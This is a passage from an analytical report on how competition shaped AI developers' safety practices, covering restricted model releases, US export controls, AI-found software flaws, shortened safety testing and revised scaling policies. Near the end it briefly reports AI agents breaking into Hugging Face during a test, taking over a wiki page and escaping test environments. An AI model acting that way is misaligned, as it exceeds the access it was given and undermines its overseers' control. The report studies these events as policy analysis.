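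The dates partly support the prediction that a leading developer will be cautious when its lead is large and less cautious as rivals catch up. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview while it was ahead, and released Fable 5 about seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. However, Anthropic still required identity checks for the strongest security abilities long after GPT-5.5 came out, so its lead can't be the only reason for its caution. No public document shows that GPT-5.5 influenced when Anthropic released Fable 5.

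The restriction also seems to have kept criminals away from the model. Anthropic's September report found no misuse of a Mythos-class model except one case of distillation, and the criminal who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model failed. But only a few hundred organisations had access, so this isn't a demanding test.

### The government's control over releases

Mythos Preview also changed American policy. The White House had prepared an executive order that would give the government early access to the most capable models, and had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May. It cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Lawfare. Critics feared that the order would slow American developers in the race with China, or that a voluntary review would become a licence. On June 2, President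 Trump signed a revised version that cut early access from 90 days to 30. The order explicitly states that it does not create a mandatory licence.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw both. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. Anthropic had just launched it for defenders "in collaboration with the US government", so the withdrawal held up the people Glasswing was supposed to help. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, though Americans lost access too. Both models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

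Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argues that the system the government created is arbitrary and acts only after the fact. Some observers wondered whether the administration was punishing a company it disliked. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and was trying to label it a supply chain risk.

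The treatment of OpenAI makes that explanation less convincing, as Lee (2026) suggests in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. On June 26 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Still, OpenAI agreed to delay a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using.

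Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, made a similar case in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so the two articles represent one person's opinion. The centre also often criticises the president. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June, and Conner concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. "Licensing" seems a fair description of a system in which a developer waits for official approval before a general release, even if no law requires the wait.

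The secrecy is harder to defend. The administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in August but did not publish it, and by October outsiders still couldn't tell which models it covered. Developers who might improve their safeguards to meet a standard can't do so without seeing it, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat competitors equally.

Government approval could in principle reduce the pressure to rush, because no developer gains much by finishing its tests early if every developer has to wait. The benefit is smaller if the rules apply only to American companies. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models. The restrictions also did little to extend the defenders' head start, because they covered Anthropic's models but not GPT-5.5, which was already public.

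### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Within about a month, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which provides internet services to other companies, found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many fixes as usual in one release. The partners' work is the largest part of the programme, but it is also the hardest to judge because nobody has published a total for their fixes.

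Anthropic publishes much more about its own search of open-source software. Volunteers maintain many of these programs, and each report means extra work for them. The figures on Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard for November 2 cover findings by all of its models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
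| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower number of fixes, counted by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. He found 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of what they received, compared with about 12% on the dashboard's count.

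KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two numbers, explains that the higher one includes every fix Anthropic knows of, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. The lower number depends on the status in the ledger. The higher number is probably more accurate, but by either count most of the reported flaws remained open.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, but it does point to a problem with reporting. Outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and fewer than a third of those had been sent to maintainers through that process. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many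 others. Slow volunteers therefore only partly explain the low number of fixes.

Anthropic has also changed how it reports flaws. In April it said that professional reviewers were checking every report before it went out, to avoid flooding maintainers. By November it had sent 63% of its reports without that check. Some maintainers had asked to receive findings this way. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces free scans for any project that wants them, but maintainers have to sort real flaws from false alarms themselves.

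Curl, a program that transfers data for an enormous number of other programs, shows how much work this can be. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the new service as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. In one analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Reviewers hired by Anthropic had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 early reports. The samples differ, but maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings are probably a better guide to the danger.

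Having models write the repairs may not solve the problem either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. The researchers chose complicated flaws, so the models might do better on ordinary ones.

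Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. That is more than three times the number of open-source fixes on the November dashboard. The head start seems to have helped organisations with their own engineers much more than it helped volunteers. Paying more people to review and repair open-source code would probably have achieved more than finding another 10,000 possible flaws.

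VulnCheck argues that the flaws weren't especially dangerous, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. But private reporting is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them, so the low number could also be a sign that the reporting worked.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) gives the wider picture. Organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a steady share of a doubled total is still a doubling:

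- 2025: 1.4% of fewer than 50,000 ≈ fewer than 700 exploited flaws
- 2026: 1.4% of 100,000 ≈ 1,400 exploited flaws

Defenders therefore have about twice as many urgent flaws to deal with, as well as a much longer list to search for them.

### The PHP emergency

Even a finished patch can help attackers, whose agents already study software updates to find the flaws those updates fix. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that much of the real harm comes from known flaws that some users haven't yet patched.

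The danger became widely known in October. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On October 21, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

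The attacks that followed were smaller than people had feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported on October 26 that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but it found no sign of mass exploitation. Quick updates and the temporary closures may have limited the attacks, or the attackers may have been less capable than defenders assumed.

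Withholding Mythos Preview couldn't have prevented this emergency, because other developers' models had found the flaws. The emergency also shows the limits of giving defenders a head start in finding flaws. The researchers who found the PHP flaws were defenders and reported them responsibly, but millions of website owners still had to install an update within days.

### Marketing and favouritism

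Garrity has suspected since the launch that Glasswing was partly a marketing campaign, because Anthropic made dramatic claims with little evidence. Calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, and Anthropic planned to charge partners for the model once their free credits ran out. But the results from Mozilla and AISI show that the model's abilities were real. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that he thought the restriction was justified. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, because it sells information about software flaws and, as KIberblick notes, ends its critique with an advertisement for its own products. Glasswing could easily have been both a sensible precaution and good marketing.

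The charge that it favoured large firms is stronger. Most of the named partners were among the world's biggest technology companies, and they could secure their products months before small competitors. Anthropic can reply that flaws in those companies' software endanger the most people, and that it also gave money and access to open-source groups. But in June, when about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, it acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

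OpenAI objected to this kind of selection in April, saying it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It was promoting its own programme at the time, and it too gave its most permissive model only to vetted users at first. Wider access lets more defenders take part but also gives impostors more chances to pass the checks. Anthropic's October programme, which any qualifying security professional can apply to join, is quite close to what OpenAI offered in April.

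## What developers promised and what they did under competition

The misuse cases contain little direct evidence that a developer weakened a safeguard because of a rival. Better evidence comes from testers who described rushed safety checks and from policies in which companies state what they will do if a competitor is less careful.

### OpenAI's shorter tests

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess the risks of its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough tests and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the story reported that GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing, while o3, which OpenAI released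 the week after the story appeared, had days.

The sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* said that demand had grown, so "they want it out faster". The two reasons probably overlap, because a company with impatient customers but no rivals could make them wait.

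This is the closest thing in the public record to staff testimony that a developer cut a safeguard to keep up. But the sources are anonymous, and the many articles about the cuts all repeat one newspaper's reporting. *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publicly said it had "relatively little time" with o3, and less than with the earlier o1. That independently confirms that one outside tester had less time, but not why. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

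The drop from six months to a few days also exaggerates the change, because OpenAI could rerun many tests already built for earlier models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper story, explains that better reasoning methods let the company improve models with less new training and release them "more often than ever". OpenAI therefore planned to rely on automated tests that could keep up, with periodic "deep dives" by experts to check that the automated results were valid. An internal advisory group can ask for a deep dive, but the framework doesn't require one before every launch. Automated tests can be fast and good, but they measure stand-ins for a danger, such as answers to written questions, and somebody still has to check whether those stand-ins are reliable.

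Release dates support OpenAI's statement that launches have sped up. Here is one pair of leading models for each company in each year:

| Developer | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o1-preview: 122 days | GPT-5.5 to the limited release of GPT-5.6: 64 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 108 days | Mythos Preview to Fable 5: 63 days |

Single pairs are a crude measure because companies decide what to call a new model. Still, both gaps fell by more than 40%, and Anthropic released other models between the two in its 2026 pair.

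There are no comparable public figures for how long testers had with the models of late 2026, so it's unclear whether testing time kept falling, levelled off or recovered. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can heavily influence when outside tests take place, what they cover and whether the results are published. OpenAI has tried to answer some of this criticism by giving more details of its outside testers' confidentiality and publication terms in its account of its external testing. Publishing the number of days each group had with each model would be more useful.

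### A clause about careless rivals

The April 2025 framework also contained a new clause about competitors. If another developer released a model with highly dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It set itself these conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
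- It must announce the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to back this up.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". According to the framework, a careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. The formal model's formula for effective safety works the same way.

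Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards score 0.9 and a rival with an equally capable model scores 0.3. OpenAI could lower its own to anything above 0.3, as long as the overall risk hardly changed. If every developer adopted this clause, safeguards could drift down towards those of the least careful company, but nobody could use the clause to go below that level, so the effect is milder than the undercutting in the race model. The condition on overall risk also greatly limits when developers could use the clause, because many bad actors use whatever is convenient and wouldn't switch to the rival's model. Weakening ChatGPT's safeguards could therefore add to the harm even if a worse-guarded model already existed.

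The clause shows that OpenAI was willing to let a safeguard depend on a rival's conduct, but there is no public sign that the company has used it to weaken one.

The clause also applies to very few kinds of misuse. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The FBI's total for losses from all internet crime in 2025 was much smaller than that dollar threshold. Romance scams, sexualised images and most extortion fall far below the threshold for severe harm, so OpenAI can change its safeguards against them without meeting any of the four conditions.

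In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) treated this as the most newsworthy change. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. The company still bans political manipulation and investigates influence campaigns, but it enforces that ban after launch, whereas a threshold in the framework can delay the launch.

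### Late and missing safety documents

Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to "publicly report" their models' abilities and risks. They did not always do so on time:

| Model | Launch | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | May 2024 | August 2024 |
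| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2025 | Weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | A six-page card after three weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None, because OpenAI said it wasn't a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at launch |

Google told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". When Google published a short version, an AI governance expert called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust (Fortune, 2025). Google had described the March release as a preview. If a preview doesn't count as a release, a company can make a model available to users months before it has to publish a safety report.

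xAI's record was worse. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final one by May 10, then missed its own deadline, according to Çelebi (2025). Çelebi also mentions a report that Grok would remove clothing from photographs of women on request, more than seven months before the flood of such images on X. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasts the missing document with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. xAI finally published a risk policy in August. Almost immediately it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that broke the policy's terms, according to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

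When a document is late, outsiders can't check the company's tests while people are already using the model. The delay doesn't make the model more dangerous if the company did the tests. It is also hard to blame the delay mainly on the race, because writing six pages takes very little time compared with training a model, and a company that has finished its tests already has most of the material. A wish to keep technical details from rivals might explain why a document has little detail, but it doesn't explain why a company would release a model without one.

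### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the strongest of the early promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did, but Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if rivals were less careful.

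Anthropic had already made smaller changes. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections, it removed sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but the timing suggests that the company fitted the standard to what it could achieve by launch.

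On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and other companies to act, but models came close to a threshold and nobody could prove that they had crossed it. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. For example, it cited the research organisation RAND, which says its highest security level for protecting a model from theft is "currently not possible".

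Competition was the central reason, though. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

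The new policy has an appendix on competitors, which comes remarkably close to the formal model:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
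| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The Anthropic policy in the first row matches the second prediction, about leaders with a large lead. It is strong evidence for that prediction, at least about what Anthropic intends to do.

Both promises to delay are hard to trigger. "Highly capable" means that models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a reasonable cost, or had dramatically accelerated AI progress, so a model that was merely excellent at hacking wouldn't qualify. A clear lead is also rare when a rival can release a similar model within weeks, as OpenAI did after Mythos Preview. The second promise requires evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five, and each independently had an 80% chance of making a strong case for its safety, the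 chance that all five could do so would be

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

One careless company is therefore enough to release Anthropic from that promise.

The change has probably had little effect on misuse so far. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its biological and chemical safeguards whatever its rivals do, and it says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but this is much less reassuring than a duty to pause, because the pressure not to will be strongest when the decision matters most. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR praised the new transparency measures but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a series of reasonable-looking exceptions adds up to a serious danger.

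Engadget also connects the change with the Pentagon, which was pressing Anthropic at the time over military use of Claude. The dates fit, but a comprehensive rewrite of a safety policy probably began before the dispute became public, and Anthropic's detailed explanation concerns other developers rather than the military. Anthropic may also have made the change simply because the promise had become hard to keep, and blamed its rivals because that was convenient. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether this was the case.

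### OpenAI slows its training

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. These steps were roughly what Anthropic had said a company could hardly do alone. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

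OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's new measures. OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test in July, and early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development of such a model until it had worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This denial seems slightly inconsistent with its own statement, which lists the break-in first and describes pausing some research work immediately afterwards.

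The new safeguards are costly. OpenAI now monitors its models during training and testing when they use tools, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the company had a fixed amount of computing power and monitored everything, it could do only

1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83%

as much of that work as before. This is the trade between safety and speed that the race model assumes, with an actual number attached, and OpenAI accepted it while competitors were close behind.

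The slowdown was still limited. Some training on Astra continued in environments that met the new standard, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stresses that the measures were not a development freeze. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had also kept quiet about another incident, in which a different group of its agents took over a German wiki page. This time, OpenAI itself was at risk, because its agents could get out of control and cause a scandal. Its response fits the prediction that developers act fastest on problems that hurt them, and a company that slows down for that reason may still do little about harm to strangers.

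### Where developers have become more careful

Some safeguards grew stronger over the same period, and competitors appear to have copied some of each other's precautions. Anthropic says that its old policy pushed it to build the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but OpenAI's framework supports the claim. In footnotes, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its new kinds of safety report parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

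Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much more about the misuse they find than they did in 2024, though the increase could reflect more abuse as well as more openness. These three companies and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. Like the tips in the fraud and influence cases, this sharing doesn't delay a launch, so it is weak evidence of restraint.

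Developers' independent safety grades also improved slightly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. Between the December 2024 and December 2025 editions, OpenAI rose from D+ to C+, Google DeepMind from D+ to C, Anthropic from C to C+ and xAI from D− to D. The institute changed its criteria between editions, so the grades aren't strictly comparable. Companies also earn credit for publishing policies, so a company can improve its grade without making its models any harder to misuse. The grades predate Anthropic's decision to drop its promise.

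### Laws, lawsuits and public pressure

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turned some voluntary promises into legal duties. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release safety information about each new frontier model by the time they launch it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Under this law, launching a model without a safety document, as happened with Grok 4, could lead to a fine as well as bad publicity.

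The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion a year, the maximum European fine would be about $300 million, while the Californian maximum for one violation would be about one hour's turnover.

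In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that relatively little of the EU's AI Act itself addresses malicious users of agents. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for extensive measures against misuse. The researchers also doubt that governments have enough technical staff to enforce the rules. The EU has delayed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or the courts, until December 2027 and August 2028.

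These laws have changed what companies publish. xAI (2025) released a new framework on December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated in it that it complied with the law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. By August, OpenAI was asking California to go further and require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training. OpenAI had just started paying for such monitoring itself, so a legal requirement would impose the same cost on its rivals. The request is self-interested, but in the formal model, a common rule of this kind also reduces what a developer loses by being cautious.

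No developer has publicly said that SB 53 or the Commission's new powers made it postpone a model or add a safeguard before launch. The clearest examples of outside pressure changing a product are instead regulators' investigations of Grok in January and the US government's informal control over releases, beginning in June. The Commission may soon use its powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after agents from both companies had escaped test environments.

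Lawsuits are also too recent to show much effect. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had announced its new monitoring three months earlier, so this lawsuit can't have prompted the change, though fear of being sued might have.

Two days later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the promise it dropped in February. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. Public criticism of this kind can make companies more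 reluctant to weaken a policy, especially if they are preparing to sell shares. But if it falls hardest on the company that made the most explicit promise, other developers may conclude that it is safer not to promise anything. There is no sign yet that the statement has changed Anthropic's plans.

### Competition, low priority or technical difficulty

Thin safeguards can have three causes, and each leaves somewhat different evidence. A company in a hurry will probably cut precautions that delay a launch but keep those that take hardly any time. If safety is a low priority, the company will neglect the quick precautions too. If a safeguard is technically difficult, even careful companies with plenty of money will lack it.

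By this standard, competition is the best explanation for OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025. Testing takes time just before a launch, and people who knew about the decision linked it to rivals. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise is the other good example, since the company gave competition as the main reason.

Low priority explains the missing documents better than competition does. Other developers published a system card at launch, and xAI missed a deadline it had set itself. Its reportedly tiny safety team would probably have caused the same delays without a race. Google's quick improvement in refusing dangerous biology questions also fits this explanation.

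Technical difficulty is a convincing explanation when every company has the same problem, such as distinguishing attackers from defenders based on a single request. The inspections outsiders would need are also difficult. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and say that the best current practice reaches only the lowest. The top two, which would give much greater confidence that a company wasn't hiding anything important, aren't yet feasible.

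However, competition makes problems harder to solve because it leaves developers less time. The laboratory trial with biology novices took about eight months, and Anthropic complains that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. At the 2026 pace of about two months between releases, a developer could launch four models during one trial. If developers released models more slowly, the science would still be hard, but the results would at least describe the models people were using.
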